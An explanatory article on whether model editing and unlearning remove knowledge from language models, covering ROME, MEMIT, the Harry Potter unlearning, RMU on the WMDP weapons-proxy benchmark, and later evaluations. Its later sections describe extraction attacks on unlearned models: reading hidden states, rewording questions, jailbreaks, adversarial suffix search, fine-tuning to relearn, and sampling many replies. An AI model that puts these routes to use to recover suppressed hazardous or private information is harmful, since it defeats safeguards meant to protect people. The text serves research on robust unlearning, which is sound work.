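# Can Editing and Unlearning Delete Dangerous or Sensitive Knowledge from Language Models?

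## What it would mean to delete knowledge from a model

Model editing and unlearning are two families of techniques for removing particular knowledge from a trained language model, such as a person's home address, the text of a novel or the steps for making a toxin. Most researchers accept that these techniques can stop a model from giving the information when asked. They disagree about whether the knowledge is gone afterwards, partly because they have different ideas of what "gone" should mean.

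### How a model holds a fact

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that, after the words "Harry Potter studies", a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights gave "magic" a probability of 22 percent, "at" 17 percent and "the" 9 percent. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour.

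A language model passes its input through a few dozen layers to predict the next token. Each layer combines its own weights with the previous layer's output to produce a hidden state, a long list of numbers for each position in the text. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last hidden state. Hidden states exist only while the model runs, so anything that lasts from the training text has to be in the weights. For each token of that text, the training program slightly adjusts nearly every weight to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training on a phone number therefore makes tiny changes to a huge number of weights, and training on the rest of the text changes those same weights too.

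As far as anyone can tell, facts mostly don't end up in one place, although they could. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls it a central finding that a single neuron (one entry in a layer's list of numbers) usually helps represent several concepts. A layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the overlap makes it very hard to match particular neurons with particular concepts.

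*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a toy case in which a hidden state of only two numbers has to hold five concepts. Each concept is a direction in the plane, and the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are active together, the reading of each is 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. That error is tolerable as long as few concepts occur at once. Deleting one of the five directions does more harm, because it shrinks the readings of its two neighbours to 1 − cos² 72° ≈ 0.90 and those of the other two concepts to 1 − cos² 144° ≈ 0.35. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and much smaller overlaps, but they also hold far more concepts.

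Researchers also cannot look up which weights hold a given fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for locating facts can be checked only against one another, and that in earlier experiments an edit's success did not depend on changing the weights those methods had identified. The LACUNA team therefore trained models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They took profiles of fictitious people, with phone numbers and driver's licences, from an existing dataset, and let the text about each group of people change only a small, preselected share of the weights. On these models, leading unlearning methods mostly missed the right weights, while a simple method that was given the true location erased the facts well. Erasing a fact from weights is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary training leaves no record of which weights hold it.

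A database administrator can delete a phone number by finding its row and removing it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model has no comparable record to remove. A developer can instead cleanly delete a document from the training text before training begins.

### Why people want deletion, and why refusal falls short of it

The oldest motive is privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as applying to trained models, though lawyers still debate that reading. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, answered an Irish regulator's question about when an AI model counts as anonymous. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*,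 the chance of extracting personal data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant.

Copyright holders have a similar complaint, and courts have disagreed about whether a model contains their works. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports a ruling that song lyrics memorised by a model are a reproduction. The law firm CMS notes that the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could still output them in recognisable form. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* contrasts this with a British ruling that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, do not store the protected works. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that refuses to print a lyric might still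 contain an unlawful copy, at least if some prompt could get it to output the lyric.

The third motive is safety. Governments worry about models that help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and the scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul suggested unlearning as one remedy.

Developers can already pursue all of these goals more cheaply by training the model on human or automated ratings until it declines certain questions. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) object in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* that clever prompts still get past such training and, more fundamentally, that the model may still contain the answer it declines to give. Refusal training teaches the model a new reply to a kind of question without ensuring that the weights that produced the old reply have changed. This is suppression, which means that the model no longer states the knowledge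 but its weights still hold it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold it.

Suppressing knowledge can be enough. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their inventors intended to suppress knowledge or remove it, and they suggest that many commercial uses need only a model that does not reveal the knowledge under expected conditions. Bogen and colleagues mention a precedent from 2019, when the EU's highest court required Google to stop showing certain search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Suppression does not resolve the complaint of a person who never wanted to be in the training text.

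### Editing one fact, unlearning a body of material

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to alter its answers about one fact or a few. The best-known method is ROME. The editor starts from a question and its answer and doesn't need to know which training documents the answer came from. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. The developer supplies a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, which covers the knowledge to keep. Examples include RMU, a method aimed at weapons knowledge, and the attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books.

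Patil and colleagues chose editing for sensitive facts because the problem is an unwanted answer to a harmless question, and editing changes answers directly. But an edit may overwrite the old answer without removing the association behind it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remnants of the old association.

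Unlearning also requires a forget set, which is hard to choose. Someone who wants to remove a song from a model rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-copies among trillions of tokens taught it the song. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that the obvious method, searching the training text for matching words or passages, often yields a forget set too poor to suppress the song. With facts, someone must also decide which related statements the model should forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should still be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

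### Four standards of deletion

"Deleted" can mean at least four things, here in order from weak to strong:

1. The model does not state the knowledge when someone asks for it plainly.
2. Nobody can extract the knowledge from the altered model, whether by clever prompts or by inspecting its weights and hidden states.
3. Further training brings the knowledge back no faster than the same training would teach it to a never-trained model.
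4. No test can tell the altered model from a never-trained model.

A never-trained model is a comparison model trained from scratch without the forget set. Extraction means recovering the knowledge without permanently changing the weights, while relearning means the knowledge returns after someone trains the model further.

An invented case shows how the standards differ. Nora Feld once posted her home phone number, 555-0142, on a gardening forum. The forum's archive became part of a model's training text. The model now gives the number to anyone who asks, and Feld wants it deleted.

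Suppose the developer trains the model to reply that it cannot share private numbers. The model refuses when a user asks for Feld's number directly, but when a user pastes in a made-up contact list in which Feld's entry breaks off after "555-", it completes the number. This model meets standard 1 but fails standard 2.

Suppose the developer instead changes the weights until no prompt gets the model to give the number and no analysis of the hidden states finds it. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on a small set of other threads from the same forum. Within an hour the model gives Feld's number again, although none of these threads contains it. The same fine-tuning could not have taught the number to a model that had never been trained on it, so the developer's change meets standard 2 but not standard 3.

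A more thorough developer alters the model so that it passes that test too. When the new training text includes the number, the altered model needs as many repetitions to learn it as a never-trained model would. But it answers every question containing Feld's name with gibberish, where a never-trained model would say it doesn't know her or make up a number. The altered model meets standard 3 but fails standard 4, and anyone who sees the gibberish can tell that somebody wanted Feld forgotten.

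Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for standard 4. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same text end with different weights. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Let Θ′ be the altered model and Θ_R a model trained only on the text that remains. Exact unlearning requires the two to have the same distribution. A common looser version, taken from the theory of differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible models that

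Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. If ε and δ are zero the distributions are identical, and small values allow a small difference.

This claim covers everything the model learned from the forget set, which can include more than facts. In an example from the same paper, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The altered model may fail every problem in that collection but still be better at mathematics in general than a model never trained on it, which would mean the collection still influences the altered model.

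The comparison model also makes extraction tests more reliable. Ren and colleagues describe an attack that tunes the numbers representing the prompt until the model produces the wanted text. Other researchers found that this attack can produce even text the model never saw, in which case the tuned prompt supplied the information. An extraction is evidence that deletion failed only if the same effort fails on a model never trained on the text.

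### When a never-trained model can work out the answer

The most a developer can do is retrain from scratch without Feld's post. The new model meets standard 4 by construction, because it was never trained on the post. But her brother's web page gives his home phone number, and a local newspaper once mentioned that the two live together. When someone asks for Nora Feld's number, the new model combines these facts and answers 555-0142, so it fails standard 1. The standards therefore run from weak to strong only when a model never trained on the deleted text would be unable to give the information.

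A model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even when every exact copy has been removed from its training text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and also found that the model could still complete a significant share. The 40 percent figure overstates how much a model can infer, because many of the passages it still completed had near-copies elsewhere in the text. When Liu's team also removed partial matches,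 the share fell to about 1 percent. Some of the passages were simply predictable, such as counting sequences.

Facts are easier to reconstruct than exact wording. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats knowledge as a set of facts and rules, such as family relations, in which some facts follow from others. To prevent a deleted fact from being deduced, a developer must also delete enough of the facts that imply it. There can be more than one smallest set of facts to delete. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can lead back to a deleted fact, including following a chain of facts, recognising an alias and ruling out the alternatives.

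Yoon and colleagues reply that none of this counts against standard 4. Unlearning removes the influence of particular documents, so a correctly unlearned model should still give the answer if the remaining documents support it. That seems right if Feld's complaint was that a company used her post without asking, but it doesn't help her if she wants strangers to stop calling. The standard is close to useless for weapons knowledge, where the model should be unable to help, whatever it learned from. Bogen and colleagues add that removal works on discrete pieces of data, but how to synthesise a toxic molecule is a pattern that a model can put together from a great deal of ordinary chemistry.

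### Who holds the weights

How strong a standard a developer needs depends partly on what an attacker can do. Patil and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. A chat user can type prompts and read replies, while someone who has the weights, as anyone can with an openly released model, can also read the hidden states at every layer.

That person can also fine-tune the model on anything and make as many attempts as the hardware allows, with nobody watching. A company that serves its model through a chat window can filter what goes in and out, notice a suspicious run of questions and later repair the model. None of this helps once the weights are public, because the copies run without the company's filter and nobody can recall them. A developer may therefore get by with standard 1 and a reasonable defence against clever prompts for a chat service, but standards 2 and 3 are the ones that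 matter for an open release.

Access also limits who can check a claim of deletion. Someone who can only chat with the model can test standard 1 and part of standard 2. Measuring relearning requires the weights, or at least a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Standard 4 also requires a model never trained on the material in question. According to Eldan and Russinovich, pretraining even the small Llama 2 model took more than 184,000 hours of processor time. Researchers often avoid this pretraining by teaching a finished model invented facts and then trying to remove them, so that the model as it was before learning those facts can serve as the comparison. Yoon and colleagues accept such substitutes if the experimenters say clearly what the substitutes stand in for.

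Even with full access to a model, a failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a method extracts the knowledge from the model but fails on a model never trained on that knowledge, then the knowledge was still there. Xu and colleagues hold that passing a set of tests supports removal only for the routes, kinds of access and times that the testers covered.

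## Methods that stop a model from stating what it knew

### Overwriting single facts

ROME grew out of an experiment on where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually made the model miss the answer, Seattle. Then they restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer and measured how much Seattle's probability recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name had a strong and unexpected effect in the middle layers. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately.

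Meng and colleagues therefore treated one matrix of weights W in such a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for the subject, and Wk, the value, carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor computes its key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

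The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying out gives W′k\* = v\*, as intended, and the values of keys that overlap little with k\* barely change.

The ROME paper tested this on thousands of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and 96 percent of the time on reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 75 percent of the time, down from 78 percent before the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

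ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which stores many changes at once by spreading each over several layers. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 99 percent of cases, and in 89 percent when the prompts were reworded. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 84 to 74 percent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row brought all three figures to about 50 percent.

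Both teams wanted to understand and correct models, and their tests are better suited to that aim than to measuring deletion. An edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so the old answer can still be fairly probable. Edits also work in only one direction. After a developer overwrites Nora Feld's phone number, the model might still give her name when asked whose number 555-0142 is. ROME changes only one layer, although the MEMIT experiments indicate that several layers contribute to recalling a fact. Patil and colleagues adapted these editing methods to deletion and could often still recover the old answer.

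### Making a model forget Harry Potter

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich, two researchers at Microsoft, tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 behave as if its training text had never included the Harry Potter books.

Running training backwards on the Harry Potter books, so that each step lowers the probability of the correct next token, is a poor way to make a model forget them, because most tokens in a novel have little to do with its story. After "Hello. My name is", the book may continue with "Harry", and penalizing that word mostly damages the model's ability to complete ordinary introductions. The penalty is also weakest where the model is most certain. Each step lowers a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, so a token at 99 percent drops very slowly. Once "Ron" has dropped as the continuation of "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the most likely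 word is "Hermione", which also draws on knowledge of the books.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to replace the model's prediction for every token in the books with the one that a model never trained on them would have made, which they call the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions by combining two techniques.

One technique starts by making the model know the books better. They trained Llama 2 further on the novels, about 2.1 million tokens, and on another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. The result, the reinforced model, completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt points to Harry Potter. If a word's score rises between the original (baseline) model and the reinforced one, the word probably owes something to the books. The formula subtracts that rise several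 times over:

v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each v is the list of scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only rises count. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Here is the calculation with invented scores for three words that could follow "Harry went back to class, where he saw":

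| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 5·2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 11 | 2 | 9 − 5·2 = −1 |
| her | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 − 5·0 = 7 |

The word "her" now has the highest score and becomes the target for training.

The formula fails when the extra training does not raise the score of a Potter word. Suppose the reinforced model, with its more detailed knowledge of the plot, gives scores of 10 for Ron, 11 for Hermione and 7 for "her". Hermione falls to −1 as before, but Ron stays at 10 and has the highest score. Training on that target would strengthen the association it was supposed to weaken. Something similar happens when the baseline model already gives a name such a high score that more training hardly changes it. Used alone, the formula had no effect on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

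The other technique deals with these cases by rewriting the books. Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a neutral substitute for each, which produced about 1,500 pairs. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The baseline model then processed the rewritten passages, and its scores on them replaced v_baseline in the formula. However, this could teach the model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". To avoid this, they trained only on the first appearance of each replaced term in a block of text and lowered the scores of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

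Finally, they fine-tuned the baseline model on the original text with the generic words as targets. In one passage, Hermione is clutching at Ron. The model receives the real names up to that point and is trained to continue with "her". They kept the real names in the input to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. If the developer merely gave Harry a new name inside the model, a user could swap the names back.

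The fine-tuning took an estimated one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability that the next word would be "magic" fell from 22 percent to 8 percent after 80 training steps and to zero after 120, while the probability of "the" rose from 9 to 57 percent. When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model described a British actor, writer and director. It lost 2.6 percentage points on one of seven standard benchmarks and at most two points on each of the others.

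Eldan and Russinovich tested what the model still knew about the Harry Potter books with 300 prompts, which they wrote with GPT-4's help. GPT-4 then graded the completions for familiarity with the books, counting a detail unique to them five times as much as an unprompted mention of wizards or other fantasy themes. After unlearning, the familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On 30 other prompts, the average probability of words specific to the books fell from 24 percent to under 1 percent.

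The altered model still leaked some knowledge, such as listing Hogwarts among fictional schools and giving "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich thought these leaks required only Wikipedia-level knowledge and suspected they came from training text outside the forget set. They also warned that their prompts might miss what a determined attacker could extract, and released the model so that others could try, which other researchers soon did. They doubted the method would work as easily on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and more ideas to remove.

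They said they aimed to imitate retraining without the books, which is close to standard 4, but they compared the altered Llama 2 only with the original. They also ran the method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after training it further on the Potter material. The original Phi-1.5 could have provided a better comparison by standing in for a model never trained on the books, but they wrote only that the results resembled those for Llama 2.

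### Weapons knowledge: WMDP and RMU

A public test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *The WMDP Benchmark* by testing knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, borders on it or forms a component of it. The biology questions, for instance, cover techniques for reconstructing viruses but not instructions for making smallpox. Academics and consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the work cost more than $200,000.

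The questions are proxies, so a model that answers them well may still be unable to plan an attack. Li and colleagues argue that low scores support a safer inference, because a model that scores low probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. Some evidence for this comes from 122 biology questions that they withheld as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

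Their unlearning method, RMU, works on hidden states. The developer picks a fairly early layer and changes the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

L_forget = E‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

Here h_new and h_old are the hidden states of the altered and original models at that layer, and E means an average over texts. The forget part pushes the hidden states of hazardous text x_f towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c is a number that sets the length. The retain part penalises any change from the original hidden states on harmless text x_r. The weight α balances the two parts. The forget set for biology was the research papers behind the questions, and for cybersecurity it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Training did not use the questions themselves. Li and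 colleagues did not apply the method to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

The first version of the paper used a different method, CUT, which was meant to push the model towards a beginner's level of knowledge. For each topic, CUT took the model's hidden states for "You are a novice at" the topic and subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it. It then pushed hidden states on hazardous text in the resulting direction. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the hidden states larger, and that a random direction did just as well. The training therefore seems to work more by giving the later layers numbers they cannot use than by turning an expert into a novice.

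These are the percentage scores for RMU before and after unlearning, from the revised version. Guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the last two columns are subjects within it.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
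| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

In the first version, CUT lowered Zephyr's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 and its MMLU score from 58.5 to 57.0. The starting scores differ between the versions, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed. Both methods did far better than the older ones that Li and colleagues tried. SCRUB, the best of the older methods on biology, lowered Zephyr's score only to 43.8 in the revised comparison. It also lowered the MMLU score by seven points and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

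Overall MMLU fell only slightly, but accuracy dropped sharply on subjects close to the target. Zephyr and Yi scored at about chance on introductory virology. A model trained without the hazardous papers would presumably still have learned textbook virology elsewhere, so anyone testing for standard 4 could tell from these scores that the models had been altered. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removes too much. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts that might have protected such subjects, but the first version of RMU worked better with a retain set quite unlike the forget set, because similar texts risked reteaching the unwanted knowledge.

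They also tested whether the knowledge survived inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the hidden states, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The first version of the paper concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", and the revised version makes a similar claim for RMU. They then attacked Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of odd tokens to add to a prompt until the model complies. The original model complied in fewer than 50 search steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

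This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The GCG test used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The probes read hidden states, which RMU is designed to disrupt, and those states can be unusable even when the weights that normally process them are intact. RMU changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, the fifth to seventh of 32 in Zephyr, so all later layers keep their original weights and whatever they stored about viruses.

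The results are more encouraging for the use Li and colleagues had in mind. A company would apply unlearning just before offering a model to the public, so that a user who got past its refusals still couldn't get dangerous information from it. Vetted virologists and security researchers could use the original model. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as one safeguard among several, warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, and admitted that anyone with the weights could train the knowledge back in.

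### What the scores establish

Researchers still use WMDP and still treat RMU as a method to beat. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces UUE, a method that brought WMDP scores below RMU's on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr while keeping MMLU scores slightly higher. The paper measures forgetting by the share of questions the model answers correctly, much as Li and colleagues did in 2024.

Such scores are good evidence for standard 1, that the model does not state the knowledge when someone asks plainly. ROME and MEMIT meet this standard for most of the facts they change, the Harry Potter method meets it apart from a few leaks, and RMU comes close on multiple-choice questions. This is useful, especially since it takes only about an hour of computing. But the scores can't show whether the weights have lost the fact or the model has merely stopped using it, because a wrong answer looks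 the same in both cases.

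## Whether the knowledge can still be found in the altered model

Researchers can test whether a deleted fact is still in the weights by trying to extract it. In 2023 Patil and colleagues tried this with facts that ROME and MEMIT had supposedly deleted.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

Their attacker collects B candidate answers from the altered model and succeeds if the right answer is among them. For N deleted facts, where y_i is the answer to question i and C_i is the list of candidates,

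AttackSuccess@B = (number of questions i for which y_i is in C_i) / N.

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for allowing an attacker more than one guess. Some attackers can check their guesses, for example by trying several passwords. Others don't need to know which guess is right. Someone who wants to harass Nora Feld can call every number on a list of twenty. And if Feld learned that a simple method produces such a list with her number on it, she probably wouldn't agree that the developer had deleted the number.

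Two of their attacks read the hidden states. A model computes the next token's probabilities by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix. Applying the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there, a technique interpretability researchers call the logit lens. In edited models, the deleted answer often became likely in the middle layers and disappeared by the last one. One attack therefore collects the most probable tokens from several layers, and the other collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between one layer and the next. A third attack requires only the ability to ask the model questions. It rewords the question many times and collects the replies, because an edit that works for one wording may fail for others.

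The experiments used harmless facts that GPT-J could already recall, 587 from the collection of statements in the ROME paper and 454 from a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Each edit trained the model to reply "dummy" to one question, and the edits worked by the usual measures. Even after ROME had deleted facts in the first collection, searching the hidden states for 20 candidate answers recovered 38 percent of them, and rewording the question recovered 29 percent. A single guess from the hidden states was right 18 percent of the time. After MEMIT edits, searching the hidden states recovered 89 percent of the answers to the Wikipedia questions. When the edits instead replaced the true answer with a false one, as ROME's inventors did, the true answer was among the 20 candidates more than 99 percent of the time in the first collection.

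Some of these successes are probably luck. If the answer is a country, twenty candidates will sometimes include it by chance, and the measure doesn't correct for that. Luck is much less likely to explain the 18 percent success rate with a single guess.

Patil and colleagues also tried to block their own attacks. Their best defence changes the final answer and spreads the probabilities at the intermediate layers as evenly as possible over all tokens. With ROME, attacks on the hidden states then recovered 2.4 percent of answers, down from 38 percent. The defence worked even against an attack it wasn't designed for, but rewording the question still recovered 28 percent. Deleting the answer under several wordings at once helped only if the attacker used the same wordings. Stronger edits reduced recovery but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 points. They concluded that true deletion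 is "a tractable but difficult problem", and that defenders may always be catching up with new attacks.

### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. Its familiarity score for Harry Potter was 77 percent lower than the original Llama 2's. The first four tests were attempts to raise that score.

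| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish and Russian | Both models scored much lower than in English, and the altered model stayed below the original |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) | Modest rise in the altered model's score |
| Opening lines or a summary of the story in the prompt | Rise in the altered model's score |
| Fine-tuning on about 1 or 10 percent of the books' text | With 10 percent, the altered model came close to the original's score before fine-tuning |
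| Trivia questions | The altered model did slightly better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on two-way choices |
| Probes that read answers from the hidden states | On easy questions, as accurate as in the original |
| An instruction to feign ignorance | The original's familiarity fell, but not as low as the altered model's |
| Related subjects | The altered model also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the films |

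The trivia result is the strongest evidence against the claim that the model forgot the books. The difference between the two models almost disappeared when they were asked for facts instead of a continuation of a story. Familiarity, by contrast, depends heavily on names and terms peculiar to the books, which the unlearning trained the model to avoid.

However, Lynch and colleagues compared the altered model with the original, not with a model that had never been trained on the novels. Such a model might also have answered many of the questions, because much Potter trivia is on Wikipedia and fan sites. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this case to argue that a never-trained model is an unreliable standard. The trivia scores are therefore good evidence that the altered model still knows about Harry Potter, but weaker evidence that it still holds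 what it learned from the books.

Instructing the original model to feign ignorance is a useful comparison because it changes no weights, so any fall in the familiarity score that it causes is suppression. The score did fall, so a low score can't by itself be evidence that knowledge was removed. The instruction also requires no training, so unlearning is only worthwhile if it lowers the score further. Eldan and Russinovich's method did, which counts in its favour, at least as a way of suppressing knowledge.

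In a much smaller test of what the model had kept, Shostack (2024, *The Boy Who Survived*) ran it on a home computer and asked it ten questions. Two of its replies named the Harry Potter series. The model correctly explained that a muggle is a person without magic in the books, but said that Terry Pratchett had written them.

### Asking the same question 128 times

Most unlearning benchmarks test only the reply a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Chat services usually pick tokens partly at random, so they also produce less likely replies. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of containing the deleted answer, the chance that at least one of 128 replies contains it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72 percent.

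Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested a range of unlearning methods by measuring the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If a reply scores 1 for giving the answer and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that at least one of the k replies gives it. They found that the first token of the answer is often the main obstacle. Once the model happens to pick that token, it produces the rest with high confidence.

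One of their tests used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Experimenters first train a model on all the authors and then have it unlearn some of them. A second model, trained only on the authors to be kept, serves as the never-trained model. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer leaked when the model chose its tokens with full randomness.

| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
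|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Never-trained | 16.9 | 62.2 |

NPO (negative preference optimization) is a common method that penalises the answers in the forget set, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced RULE, which repeatedly samples replies from the model, adds to the forget set any that leak the knowledge, and trains the model again.

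The other rows should be read against the last one, because a model that never saw the answers still produced 62 percent of them in 128 tries by guessing. Before unlearning, the model was 26 points above that level, and after NPO it was still 12 points above it. By this measure NPO removed about half of the difference, so it partly worked, although 74.5 percent looks like total failure on its own. RULE is far below the guessing level, so it must have made the model avoid the right answers or stop making plausible guesses. It protects the information well, but anyone comparing the resulting model with one that never saw the answers could easily tell them apart.

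On the WMDP biology questions, the model altered with RMU also leaked more as the number of sampled replies grew. It leaked almost nothing when replies were sampled with little randomness. WMDP has no comparison model trained without the hazardous knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from guessing.

### Persistent questioning

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested RMU, NPO and two methods related to NPO on TOFU with adversarial prompts. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Before unlearning, 87.5 percent of replies leaked. Afterward, the figure was 84.3 percent for RMU and 72.8 percent for NPO, with the other two methods in between. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to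 forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery.

The gap is real, but the figures probably exaggerate it. Gupta and colleagues compared the altered models with a never-trained model on plain questions, and one method related to NPO matched it almost perfectly. They report no such comparison for the adversarial prompts, so readers can't subtract lucky guesses from those results. Some of the answers are easy to guess. Their main example of a recovered fact is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and his surname means "the Kuwaiti".

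The judge also made mistakes. According to TOFU, this author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. One altered model said that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave that reply 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and the third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. The judge probably made these mistakes because its scores closely followed the number of words a reply shared with the reference answer. TOFU's answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoided word overlap on TOFU for this reason. The adversarial test was also small, with 40 questions about two authors.

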